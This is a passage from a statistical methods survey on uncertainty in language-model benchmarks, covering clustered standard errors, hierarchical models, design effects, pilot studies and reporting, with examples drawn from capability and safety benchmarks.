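The interval for 8,387 scores comes from Temkit, and the one for items is converted from the item-clustered interval that Temkit reports for the standardised effect. The last two intervals treat each model's published average, or each developer's mean of those averages, as one observation. Temkit also computed standard errors clustered by model, but they appear only in a results file that accompanies the paper.

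Temkit emphasises items because rho was 0.066 within items and 0.026 within models. The item does matter more for an individual score, but the uncertainty of the average also depends on cluster size. Each item has about 133 scores and each model about 700, which gives design effects of about 10 for items and 19 for models. The item-clustered interval therefore suits a claim about these 12 models, while a claim about language models in general needs an interval at least as wide as the model-clustered one. Both the item-clustered and model-clustered intervals exclude zero.

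The average is hard to interpret whichever interval is used. The paper's formula defines the bias score as the change in the share of a target answer, which is "no" after mostly negative or balanced histories and "yes" after mostly positive ones. The average scores for these three conditions were −0.113, −0.101 and +0.053, so all three represent a shift towards "yes", although Temkit interprets the negative overall average as a shift towards "no". Examples in the paper support the first reading. After a mostly negative history, GPT-4.1 Nano changed its verdict on several comments from "no" in all ten runs to "yes" in all ten. The overall average is a poor measure of both the direction and the size of the effect because it combines shifts that count as negative in two conditions and positive in the third.

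**Temporal illusions.** Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, tested whether language models share human illusions about time, such as the impression that an empty evening lasts longer than a busy one. They generated 6,684 pairs of short stories from 115 templates, about 58 pairs per template, and asked 14 models which event in each pair felt longer. For the models' results, they clustered standard errors by template and used a t distribution for illusions with few templates. This is the right choice for claims about a particular model.

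Clustering on templates may still miss some related items. Some templates for one illusion fill their gaps from only five pairs of activities, such as checking email and working on an urgent project, so two stories from different templates can contrast the same activities. If the conclusion is meant to hold for other activities, the pairs are a second clustering dimension, with only five clusters.

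Some of the results are averages over all 14 models. An interval for such an average applies to models in general only if it accounts for variation between models as well as between templates. Bao and Srikumar account for both when they compare the models with 60 human participants on a separate set of 250 hand-edited pairs. The models chose the answer predicted by the psychological literature 17 percentage points more often than the participants did, with a 95% interval of 12 to 21 points. The analysis treats the 14 models as independent draws, although they come from only five developers and five are from OpenAI. The interval is therefore probably too narrow for models in general, but it would have to be much wider to include zero.

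## Using a hierarchical model instead of clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error allows for any correlation within a group but doesn't describe it. A hierarchical model, also called a mixed-effects or multilevel model, describes the correlation by giving each source, family and item its own effect on the score. Gelman (2017), in *A debate about robust standard errors*, has little interest in corrected standard errors and prefers to model the variation directly.

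### The model and its terms

For 0/1 scores, evaluators usually model the log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), because log-odds can take any value while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. If items are nested in families and families in sources, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + source effect + family effect + item effect.

Here p is the language model's chance of success on an item in one run, and the intercept μ is the log-odds of success for an item whose effects are all zero. The source, family and item effects are random draws from normal distributions with mean zero, and the software estimates a separate variance for each of the three types. An effect of 1 raises the chance of success from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%.

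For crossed dimensions, the terms follow the rows and columns of the grid:

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + framing effect + topic effect + combination effect.

In the R package lme4, the right-hand side of this formula is `1 + (1 | framing) + (1 | topic) + (1 | framing:topic)`, where each bracketed term adds one set of random effects.

Estimating the item or combination effect requires several answers per item. If a benchmark collects one answer per item and 60% are correct, the language model may have a 60% chance of solving each item, or it may always solve 60% of the items and never the rest. Gory, Craigmile and MacEachern (2016), in *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, show that such data contain no information about the variance between items. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), on benchmarks that use language models as judges, collects three runs for this reason. The same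 limit applies to sources. Qiu points out that if a benchmark has one repository for each programming language, for example, no method can estimate the variance between repositories from the sample alone.

A hierarchical model also estimates each family's success rate, by moving the observed rate towards the overall rate. If overall accuracy is 60% and rho is 0.5, then in a simple linear version of the model, a family with two correct answers out of two has an estimated rate of 87% instead of 100%, and a family with ten out of ten has 96%. This partial pooling makes the estimates for small families more stable.

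### Why the intercept is not the average accuracy

The intercept describes a typical item, not the average over items, because log-odds and probabilities are not proportional. At a log-odds of 2, the chance of success is 88%. An item easier by 2 has a 98% chance, which is 10 points higher, while an item harder by 2 has a 50% chance, which is 38 points lower. Variation between items therefore pulls the average towards 50%.

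The average accuracy is the integral

∫ 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) × f(x) dx,

where f is the normal density with mean μ and a variance equal to the sum of the variances of all the random effects. The integral has no general closed form, but Gory and colleagues use a recursion that gives exact values at some points:

| Intercept (μ) | Total variance of the effects | Success rate at the intercept | Average success rate |
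|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 81.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 93.2% |
| −4 | 2 | 1.8% | 4.1% |

The last row matters for safety tests. If p is the chance of a harmful answer, an evaluator who converts only the intercept would report less than half the true average rate.

Simulation is the easiest way to convert the result:

1. Add up the estimated variances of all the random effects.
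2. Draw many values from a normal distribution with mean μ and this total variance.
3. Convert each value x to a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and average the probabilities.
4. In a Bayesian analysis, repeat this for every posterior draw of μ and the variances, then report the middle 95% of the averages.

The result is the expected success rate on an item from a new, randomly chosen source. It corresponds to the cluster-weighted score, not the item-weighted one.

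### Narrower intervals in exchange for assumptions

A hierarchical model can give a more precise estimate than a plain average because it assumes more about the data. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested this in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), using simulated data and results from 22 language models. The report covers three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

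NIST's summary compares three methods on GPQA-Diamond. For accuracy on the wider population of questions, the simple average had the widest intervals, followed by a regression-free method that averages more trials per question, and then the mixed model. The estimated accuracies were similar. For accuracy on the exact questions in the benchmark, the simple average's intervals were much wider than the regression-free method's, as expected, because its formula allows for a new draw of questions.

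The mixed model's advantage depends on specifying it correctly. A model with a random effect only for each question treats two questions on one passage as unrelated, so the evaluator has to add a passage effect. The assumed distribution can also be wrong. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) used HiBayES, a Bayesian framework from UK AISI, to analyse 11,650 attempts by four language models at the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of AI agents. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A beta-binomial model, which allows for such extremes, fitted these data better than a binomial one.

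In a Bayesian hierarchical model, the prior matters most when there are few clusters. Two or three clusters provide little information about the variance between clusters, and a prior based on earlier benchmarks can keep the estimate within a plausible range. If the prior is wrong, however, there are too few clusters to correct it.

HiBayES has an example with only two clusters. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items and modelled the two domains as draws from a common distribution. The standard deviation between domains had a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which gives a 95% probability to values below 0.2. The estimated accuracies were 47% and 84%, a difference of 1.8 in log-odds, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.3 if the prior is ignored. With the prior, the most likely value is only about 0.35. The low value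 barely affects the estimates for the two domains, because both have plenty of items, but it could make a prediction for a third domain far too confident.

In this example, weighting every item equally gives an overall accuracy of 78%, while the hierarchical estimate is about 66%, midway between the domain accuracies. The two figures estimate different quantities, although Luettgau and colleagues say that the usual average overestimates performance.

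The intervals for the two domains are no more cautious than the ordinary ones:

| Domain | HiBayES 95% interval | Independent-items 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 44% to 49% | 44% to 50% |
| Reasoning | 83% to 85% | 83% to 85% |

Luettgau and colleagues' intervals are almost the same as conventional 95% intervals because their model includes no effect for items or passages. About half of the reasoning items come from RACE-H, which asks several questions per passage, and a hierarchical model accounts only for the levels that the evaluator includes. The paper describes its intervals as wider than the conventional error bars, but those bars extend one standard error to each side, whereas a 95% interval extends about two.

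Their rule for equivalence is also unreliable. It treats two language models as equally good if one model's interval lies inside the other's, but a very small test produces an interval wide enough to contain almost any other.

### Dividing the variance among items, prompts and judges

A hierarchical model estimates how much each source of variation contributes, while a clustered standard error gives only a single number. NIST gives an example using two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. On questions about small tables, the models' results were consistent for each question but differed more between questions. On questions about logical fallacies, more of the variation came from repeated answers to the same question.

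Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends the division to the judges, the language models that grade the answers. The analysis uses a linear model with crossed effects:

score = overall mean + item + prompt wording + temperature + judge + two-way interactions + remainder + variation between repeated runs.

The items and prompt wordings are random, and the temperatures and judges are fixed. On MMLU, which has an answer key and so needs no judge, the tested language models replace judges as a factor.

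Messing applied the model to AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using 141 answers, three judges and five prompt wordings. Messing also applied it to 200 MMLU questions, using three language models and four prompt wordings. The table below shows how much each component contributed to the variance of the average score.

| Part | AILuminate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Items within categories | 20.8% | 72.2% |
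| Differences between categories | under 5% | 7.7% |
| Judges (AILuminate) or tested models (MMLU) | 43.8% | 6.7% |
| Item × judge or item × tested model | 16.7% | 10.5% |
| Prompt wording × judge | 12.4% | – |
| Prompt wording | under 0.5% | 2.7%, with interactions |

Judges account for most of the variance on AILuminate partly because there are only three of them, so averaging reduces the variance from judges much less than the variance from items. With any one judge removed, the judge-related terms accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance, compared with 73% for the full panel. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found a larger share on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. With one judge and one answer per scenario, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance of the benchmark score.

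These shares depend on what the evaluator includes. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU wording, which did not ask for an answer letter, because many of its responses were cut off. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share from 2.7% to 70%. Using log-odds instead of a linear scale changed the shares much less, to 71.4% for items and 6.1% for prompts.

The AILuminate analysis may also fail to account for how some items are related. The 141 answers are four language models' responses to only 36 prompts, and Messing's main formula includes no prompt effect. If the four responses to a prompt were always equally safe, the items' contribution to the variance would be about four times as large.

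Messing also shows that leaving out the judges does more harm as the number of items grows. One simulation was based on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, and the target was the average over three judges and five wordings. Intervals that used one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000. The single judge was another cause common to every item, so more comparisons narrowed the interval around that judge's own average instead of the target.

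The corrected intervals had coverage of at least 95%, but they were wider than this target required because they allow for new judges, even though the model treats the judges as fixed. Messing acknowledges that they are too conservative for a fixed panel, with coverage of 99% to 100% in some simulations. For a claim about judges in general, the intervals are too narrow, because three judges give a poor estimate of the variance between judges and the method still uses a multiplier of 1.96.

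### Clusters inferred from text embeddings

All these models require cluster labels. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, instead infer the clusters from text embeddings. For a benchmark with n prompts, their method works as follows:

1. Draw a number of clusters, S, from a prior centred on about n/2.
2. Group the prompts into S clusters by the similarity of their embeddings.
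3. Give each cluster one success probability, shared by all its prompts, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Draw this probability from its posterior distribution.
4. Average the S probabilities, giving every cluster the same weight.
5. Repeat these steps thousands of times. Weight each average by how well its grouping explains the observed successes.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four sets of 36 to 64 prompts from Garak, a tool that scans language models for security weaknesses. Two small open models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, answered each prompt 25 times. The team treats the inferred number of clusters as the effective sample size, and the number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times that number. With sentence embeddings, the method reduced average prediction error by 4% to 73% compared with methods that ignore the clusters.

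The reduction in error shows that similar prompts have similar success rates, but not that the intervals are right. The team measured the error by holding out a fifth of the prompts at a time and predicting their results. Each fifth contained prompts from every human-labelled cluster, so most held-out prompts were similar to some in the remaining data. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method predicts results for an entirely new kind of attack.

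Counting clusters is also correct only if all prompts in a cluster have the same success probability. If the probabilities differ, each additional prompt adds some information. The earlier benchmark, with 10 families of 10 items and a rho of 0.5, had an effective sample size of 18, not 10.

Equal weighting changes the target, and on one set it changes the comparison between the two models. The prompts in this set try to elicit control codes that can disrupt other software:

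| Method | Mamba, attack success | Pythia, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts treated as independent | 31% (22% to 40%) | 21% (13% to 28%) |
| Clusters from sentence embeddings | 26% (24% to 28%) | 24% (24% to 24%) |
| Clusters labelled by people | 20% (20% to 20%) | 23% (23% to 24%) |

Mamba looks clearly more vulnerable when each prompt has equal weight, but slightly less vulnerable when each human-labelled cluster has equal weight. Neither result corrects the other. Weighting clusters equally is reasonable if every kind of attack matters equally, but the clusters should then be based on a definition of the kinds of attack, not on the grouping that best fits the scores.

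The intervals in the table are a more serious problem. Finding fewer independent prompts than expected should normally widen the interval, but with sentence embeddings the method's interval was narrower than the ordinary one in all eight combinations of prompt set and language model. This happened because step 4 averages only over the observed clusters, which leaves out the variation from drawing new ones. With 25 answers per prompt, each cluster's success rate is known quite precisely, so the interval reflects little besides the randomness of the answers and the uncertainty about the grouping.

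The size of this omission is easy to calculate when the clusters are known. Suppose that ten families have ten prompts each, with 25 answers per prompt, and that the success rate is 95% in five families and 25% in the other five. Steps 3 and 4 give an average of 60% with an interval of about plus or minus 1.4 points, which is suitable for conclusions about these ten families. Conclusions about the kinds of attack they represent require treating the ten family averages as draws from a wider population, which widens the interval to plus or minus 26 points.

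The method could apply to the wider population if it modeled the clusters' success rates as draws from a common distribution with an unknown mean, and the evaluator reported an interval for that mean. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova's Bayesian method for known clusters does this.

The embeddings are weak evidence that the items are related. Llewellyn and colleagues computed the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and close to 1 for strongly clustered ones. Their values ranged from 0.61 to 0.90 on 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. But real sentences never fill the embedding space evenly, so almost any collection of text would probably exceed 0.5.

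### Choosing an approach

For one overall score with many clusters of similar size, the clustered standard error is the better default. It doesn't require assuming a distribution for the effects or converting from log-odds, and it keeps the published score as the estimate. A hierarchical model is preferable when the evaluator wants to know which source of variation matters most, needs estimates for small families, or has reliable information from earlier benchmarks about how much clusters vary. With few clusters, the evaluator should repeat a Bayesian analysis with several plausible priors and report how much the interval changes. Lin (2026) accepts either approach in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* and recommends reporting the number of clusters and rho in both cases.

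Neither approach suits very small tests. Arawjo (2026) says in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that mixed models are hard to fit to small evaluations, and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

A low rho is not a reason to avoid a hierarchical model. Weidener and colleagues chose clustered standard errors for RefusalBench partly because these need no distributional assumptions, which is a good reason. They also noted that differences between requests explained only 2.2% of the variance, but each request had about 90 answers, so even a rho of 0.022 would give an average refusal rate a design effect of about 3.

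It is often worth computing both intervals, because a disagreement can reveal a mistake:

| Disagreement | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| The estimated scores differ | Different weights for items and clusters, or an intercept that the evaluator did not convert |
| The hierarchical interval is much narrower | A missing effect, a between-cluster variance estimated at zero, or a prior that favours small variances |
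| The hierarchical interval is much wider | Too few clusters for the clustered standard error, or a prior that favours large variances |

Evaluators can easily overlook a variance estimate of zero. In a simulation for *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, the software estimated both variance components at zero even though the data contained clusters. The mixed model therefore treated the items as independent, so the evaluator switched to Miller's clustered formula.

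Leaving an effect out of the hierarchical model is a particular risk when comparing language models. The same paper compares six language models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. With an effect for each subject only, the standard error of a difference between two language models was 1.57 points. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from paired differences. Even with both effects, the hierarchical model assumes that one language model's advantage over another is the same in every subject. An effect that both language models share cancels in the comparison, so if subjects or families are sampled, the evaluator should add an effect for each combination of language model and family. In the earlier example with ten families, omitting this term would give a standard error of about 4.5 points instead of 7.5.

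In Burnat and Davidson's pilot with 20 items, the clustered test for refusals was borderline, but a Bayesian mixed model gave 95% intervals that excluded zero. A similar omission may explain the disagreement, because the mixed model had an effect for each item's general tendency to produce refusals but not for differences in how items respond to the framing.

King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, argue that a large difference between ordinary and robust standard errors is a sign that the model is misspecified and that its other estimates are probably biased too. Aronow (2016), in *A Note on "How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix"*, disputes this. The warning matters little for a plain benchmark average, because correlation between items changes the uncertainty of the average but doesn't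 bias it. It matters more when an evaluator uses a logistic model to estimate average accuracy, since a wrong distribution for the random effects can then shift the estimate as well as its interval.

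## Planning how many sources and items to use

If a benchmark draws on only two repositories or four framings, no formula can fully make up for having so few, so the evaluator has to choose the number of sources as well as the number of items before running the benchmark.

### Why extra sources help more than extra items

A plan can start from n, the number of items that would be enough if they were all unrelated. With C clusters of m items each, the design effect raises the requirement, and solving for m gives

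m = n(1 − rho) / (C − n × rho).

The number of clusters must therefore exceed n × rho, however many items each cluster contains. Suppose that an evaluator expects an accuracy of 60% and wants a standard error of 4 points. Unrelated items would require n = 0.24 / 0.04² = 150. If rho is 0.5, the benchmark needs more than 75 families:

| Families | Items per family | Total items |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | 75 | 5,700 |
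| 80 | 15 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 |

*How to design efficient cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Eldridge and colleagues, 2017) gives the same minimum for medical trials that assign whole hospitals to a treatment. In its example, rho is 0.03 and assigning women individually would require 228 per arm. With seven hospitals per arm, each hospital must recruit 1,383 women, for a total of 19,362. Using nine hospitals per arm reduces this to 103 women per hospital and 1,854 in total.

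A new source usually costs more than a new item because someone has to write and check a template or set up a repository. If setting up a source costs k times as much as adding an item, the variance for a fixed budget is smallest when each source has about √(k(1 − rho) / rho) items. For k = 25, this is 3 items per source if rho is 0.74 and 28 if rho is 0.03.

A mistaken rho therefore leads to a poor design. As noted earlier, De Silva and colleagues probably overestimate how alike the questions on one DiagnosticIQ rule are. With k = 25, their rho of about 0.9 leads to a design with two questions per rule. The variation they observed between rules implies a rho of at most about 0.26, and using 0.26 leads to eight questions per rule.

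### Predicting precision from earlier results

Qiu tested whether existing results can predict how much precision a benchmark loses when it concentrates the same number of items on fewer sources. The study simulated many small benchmarks by drawing items from a large pool and measured the standard deviation of their scores. It used separate data to make the predictions:

| | GSM-Symbolic | SWE-bench Verified |
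|---|---|---|
| Pool | 250 templates at three levels of difficulty, 20 variants each | 500 tasks from 12 repositories |
| Results | 64 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model | One attempt per task from each of 129 public submissions |
| Size of a simulated benchmark | 100 problems | 40 tasks |
| Data for the prediction | Templates from 15 seed questions | 10 submissions |
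| Data for checking it | Templates from the other 85 seed questions | The other 119 submissions |
| Random splits of the data | 20 | 100 |

The design effect alone was not accurate enough, because the simulated benchmarks often used a large share of the available sources. Qiu therefore used a standard formula from survey sampling:

variance of the score = sum over difficulty levels of w² × [ (1 − s/S) × B / s + (1 − m/M) × W / (sm) + A / (sm) ].

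Here w is the weight of a difficulty level in the score. The benchmark uses s of the level's S sources, and m of the M problems in each of these sources. B is the variance between sources, W is the variance between problems within a source, and A is the variance from randomness in the model's answers. This analysis doesn't divide SWE-bench into levels, so the sum has only one term.

The factors (1 − s/S) and (1 − m/M) are finite-population corrections. If a benchmark uses 30 of 40 templates, only a quarter of the between-template term remains, because only the ten unused templates can make the score differ from the full pool's. If it uses all 40, the term is zero. The A term has no correction because the model could always give new answers.

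These corrections are right only if the target is the score on the whole pool, as in this study. For a claim about all templates someone could write, S is practically unlimited, so the factor (1 − s/S) is close to 1 even if the benchmark uses every existing template.

The following table shows each design's standard deviation as a multiple of the standard deviation in the most spread-out design. That design has 100 templates with one problem each for GSM-Symbolic, and 40 tasks drawn at random for SWE-bench. All values are medians.

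| Design | Predicted, without corrections | Predicted, with corrections | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM-Symbolic** | | | |
| 50 templates × 2 problems | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 20 × 5 | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| **SWE-bench Verified** | | | |
| 8 repositories × 5 tasks | 1.24 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 × 10 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 2 × 20 | 1.56 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| 1 × 40 | 1.56 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

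For GSM-Symbolic, the corrections mainly affect the spread-out design. That design uses 40 of 85, 30 of 85 and 30 of 40 templates at the three levels, so the corrections roughly halve its between-template term. In units of the spread-out design's uncorrected variance, and with a rho of 0.74, they lower its variance from 1 to about 0.62. They lower the variance of the 10 × 10 design only from 7.7 to about 7.3, because ten templates are a small share of the pool. The standard deviation of the 10 × 10 design is then √(7.3 / 0.62), or about 3.4, times that of the spread-out design, instead of √7.7, or 2.8, times.

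On SWE-bench, sampling five tasks from each of eight repositories gave a slightly more precise score than drawing 40 tasks at random. Only ten repositories have at least five tasks, so using eight of them removes 80% of the between-repository term in the variance, whereas a random draw lets each repository's share of the tasks vary.

Repositories accounted for a median of only 3.4% of the variance in task results, but drawing the 40 tasks from two repositories still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. The 40 tasks then gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Giving every repository the same chance of selection also made the average score 3 to 4 points lower than the score on all 500 tasks. Adjusting for task difficulty removed most of this bias and reduced the standard deviation to about 5.5 points in every design, a larger improvement than any choice of repositories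 achieved.

The SWE-bench predictions apply to a typical submission, but rho ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for the middle 90% of submissions. A team should therefore plan with the value of rho given earlier, then recompute it from its own results.

An evaluator computes the standard deviation for several designs and, among those that are precise enough, picks the one that takes the least work. For GSM-Symbolic, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 2.6 points with 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.4 with 20 and 9.1 with ten. If the limit is 4 points, 50 templates with two problems each are enough, and the measured standard deviation for this design was also 3.9. With only 20 templates, increasing the problems per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

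### Repairing an interval with an outside estimate of rho

The usual interval gives no warning that a benchmark has too few sources. In Qiu's simulations with the full GSM-Symbolic pool, its average width stayed between 13.4 and 13.8 points for all four designs, while the true standard deviation more than tripled:

| Design | Standard deviation | Coverage, independent items | Coverage, resampling templates |
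|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The 99% in the first row is too high because the independent-items formula has no finite-population correction.

Resampling whole sources worked worse on SWE-bench. The intervals' coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With two repositories, the interval's width depends entirely on the difference between their averages, which may be small by chance. With one, every resample contains the same repository, so the interval has no width.

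An estimate of rho from other data can supply the missing information. The evaluator uses it to compute the design effect, then multiplies the independent-items standard error by its square root. For ten templates with ten problems each, 3.4 points × 2.77 gives 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2. Intervals widened this way had coverage of 93% to 98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic designs and 94% to 95% on SWE-bench, even with a single repository. The evaluator should not multiply by the larger ratio of 3.5 in the earlier table. That ratio is relative to a design whose standard deviation is small because it uses much of the pool, and the independent-items standard error does not include that reduction.

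These results do not show that an outside rho is always better than a clustered standard error. Qiu compared it only with simple resampling, not with a jackknife or a t multiplier, which might have done well with ten templates. But with two repositories the t multiplier would be 12.7, and with one, no method that uses only the benchmark's own results can work. The SWE-bench test is also fairly easy to pass, because the prediction and the check use the same 500 tasks. It supports claims about the score on those tasks, but not about new repositories.

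Widening the intervals did not fix their coverage for pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of 16 attempts. Coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. One likely reason is that 16 attempts at a problem give just one pass@16 result, either 0 or 1, so 15 seed questions provide little information about the variance between templates. The estimates of rho had a median of 0.28 but ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 across splits. The simple widening factor may also omit features of the sampling plan that matter more for pass@16. Qiu could not separate these causes and recommends labelling such intervals as uncalibrated.

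### Choosing the pilot data

The pilot must contain several items from each source, because one item per source gives no information about rho. Miller recommends drawing whole clusters to estimate it.

To test a prediction fairly, the evaluator also has to keep sources related to the pilot's out of the data used for checking. Qiu first split the GSM-Symbolic templates at random within each difficulty level. No template was in both parts, but most of the pilot's roughly 35 seed questions also supplied templates of a different difficulty to the other part. When the data were split by seed question instead, the results for single attempts were almost unchanged, but for pass@16 the estimate of rho fell from 0.42 to 0.28 and coverage with ten templates fell from 80% to 76%. Part of this change may be due to the new pilot having only 15 seed questions. A pilot with 24 separate questions again gave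 a rho of 0.42.

Small pilots can give badly wrong predictions. With six seed questions, the predicted ratio for the 10 × 10 design was between 38% too low and 20% too high in 90% of the splits. With 15 seed questions, the range was 11% too low to 16% too high. On SWE-bench, three earlier submissions were almost as useful as ten.

Research on medical trials is less encouraging. *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?* (2016) concludes from simulations that pilots are usually too small to estimate rho well, and that trials planned from them also tend to be too small. One reason for the difference is that errors in rho matter more when rho is low and clusters are large. With 100 items per cluster, a rho of 0.05 instead of 0.01 triples the design effect from 2 to 6. With ten variants per template, a rho of 0.76 instead of 0.72 raises it only from 7.5 to 7.8. Another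 is that the SWE-bench pilots included every task from every repository, which a pilot for a new benchmark can't do. An evaluator with only a small pilot should therefore plan with a rho near the top of the plausible range.

A pilot can also require more answers than the evaluation itself. The GSM-Symbolic pilot used 2,560 answers, compared with 1,600 for a benchmark of 100 problems. A pilot is worth running if a team will evaluate many versions of a similar model, but rho can change from one model to another. A team can use old results instead of running a pilot if those results include the score on each item.

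An accurate prediction from the design effect doesn't prove that shared sources cause the extra variance. In Qiu's MATH-500 test, described earlier, the design effect predicted a 3.14-fold increase in the standard deviation, and the measured increase was 2.87-fold. But that increase came only from the changing mix of subjects and difficulties. The evaluator should therefore hold this mix constant before estimating rho for the sources that can still change.

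### Planning a comparison of two models

For a comparison, the evaluator has to plan with the paired differences, whose variance and rho are usually lower than those of the scores. Miller gives a formula for the number of unrelated items. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, it is

n = 7.85 × (variance of one paired difference) / δ².

In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, or 727 after correcting the paired-variance error mentioned earlier. If the questions come in clusters, the evaluator multiplies the required number of questions by the design effect of the paired differences.

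*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies this approach to MMLU-Pro, treating its 14 subjects as clusters of about 859 questions each. The benchmark was too small to separate four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten if the questions were treated as independent, and six if they were treated as clustered. Separating the fourth- and fifth-ranked models required 432 questions assuming independence but 13,621 assuming clustering, which is more than the benchmark contains.

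The larger number assumes that each subject still has 859 questions, so the evaluator needs about 16 subjects, not just more questions on the same 14. The two numbers imply a rho of about 0.036 for the differences. At that rho, the evaluator would need at least 432 × 0.036 subjects, which is more than 15, however many questions each subject had. If the evaluator wants to compare the models only on these 14 subjects, the subjects are fixed and 432 questions are enough.

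### A crossed safety benchmark

In a crossed design, the evaluator has to divide the budget between two dimensions. Suppose that a team plans to put 200 harmful requests into 10 framings each, for a total of 2,000 prompts, and that a pilot suggests a compliance rate of 30%. The variance of a single score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Assume that 30% of it comes from requests, 10% from framings and 60% from the remainder. The earlier formula for a full grid then gives

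variance of the average = 0.063 / 200 + 0.021 / 10 + 0.126 / 2,000 = 0.00248.

The standard error is 5.0 points. Treating the prompts as independent would give 1.0 points, and clustering on requests alone would give 1.9. The framings account for a tenth of the variance of a single score but 85% of the variance of the average. With a t multiplier based on the number of framings, the main options compare as follows:

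| Requests × framings | Prompts | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 10 | 2,000 | 5.0 points | ±11.3 points |
| 400 × 10 | 4,000 | 4.8 points | ±10.8 points |
| 200 × 20 | 4,000 | 3.7 points | ±7.8 points |
| 80 × 25 | 2,000 | 4.1 points | ±8.5 points |

Doubling the requests to 400 barely helps, and even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 4.6 points. Collecting more answers to each prompt could not reduce the standard error below 4.9. Using 80 requests and 25 framings would give a smaller standard error than 400 requests and ten framings, with half as many prompts. If the claim concerns only the ten original framings, they are treated as fixed. The standard error is then 1.9 points, and doubling the requests reduces it to 1.4.

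This plan depends on an uncertain estimate of the framing variance. Even if the pilot used all ten framings, the estimate would have a standard deviation of roughly half the true variance. If the true variance were twice the estimate, the standard error of the original design would be 6.8 points.

Messing plans evaluations the same way but adds terms for judges, temperatures and interactions. For the AILuminate safety benchmark, using fewer items and more judges would reduce the standard error by 9% at the same cost. Keeping all 141 items but using three judges and three prompt wordings would reduce it by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeated runs, would cost 120 times as much and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

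Messing tested plans on MMLU by comparing the scores they produced with the true accuracy on the question pool. A plan that asked each question three times with the same wording had errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those of a plan based on a 30-question pilot. The pilot-based plan used its budget for new questions first and added other wordings only after it had used the whole pool.

### What to report

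Readers can't judge an interval without knowing which sources of variation it includes. The public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, computes its intervals only from repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. These intervals don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Messing's reanalysis also accounts for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, and its intervals overlap for all 16 pairs.

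Safety reports often leave out even more. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents described how the trials were related.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break European law, is a better example to follow. It states that its 600 requests are variations on 60 originals, averages ten answers to each request, and gives both the ordinary and the clustered interval. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

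For the benchmark with 200 requests and 10 framings, a complete report could contain the following:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Average compliance over harmful requests and framings of this kind, including new ones |
| Counts | 600 harmful answers to 2,000 prompts, one answer per prompt |
| Clustering dimensions | Requests and framings, crossed and both treated as sampled |
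| Fixed dimensions | Categories of harm |
| Selection | How many framings the team tried, and whether it saw results before choosing ten |
| Cluster counts and sizes | 200 requests with 10 prompts each, 10 framings with 200 prompts each |
| Estimator | Two-way jackknife |
| Critical value | 2.26, from the t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom |
| Result | 30%, standard error 5.0 points, 95% interval 19% to 41% |

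The report should name the estimator, because "clustered standard error" can refer to several formulas. Most software defaults to one of the three main one-way versions, but MacKinnon finds that this version never seems preferable to the other two, CR2 and the jackknife. If the evaluator widened the interval with a rho from other data, the report should give the value of rho and the models and items it came from.

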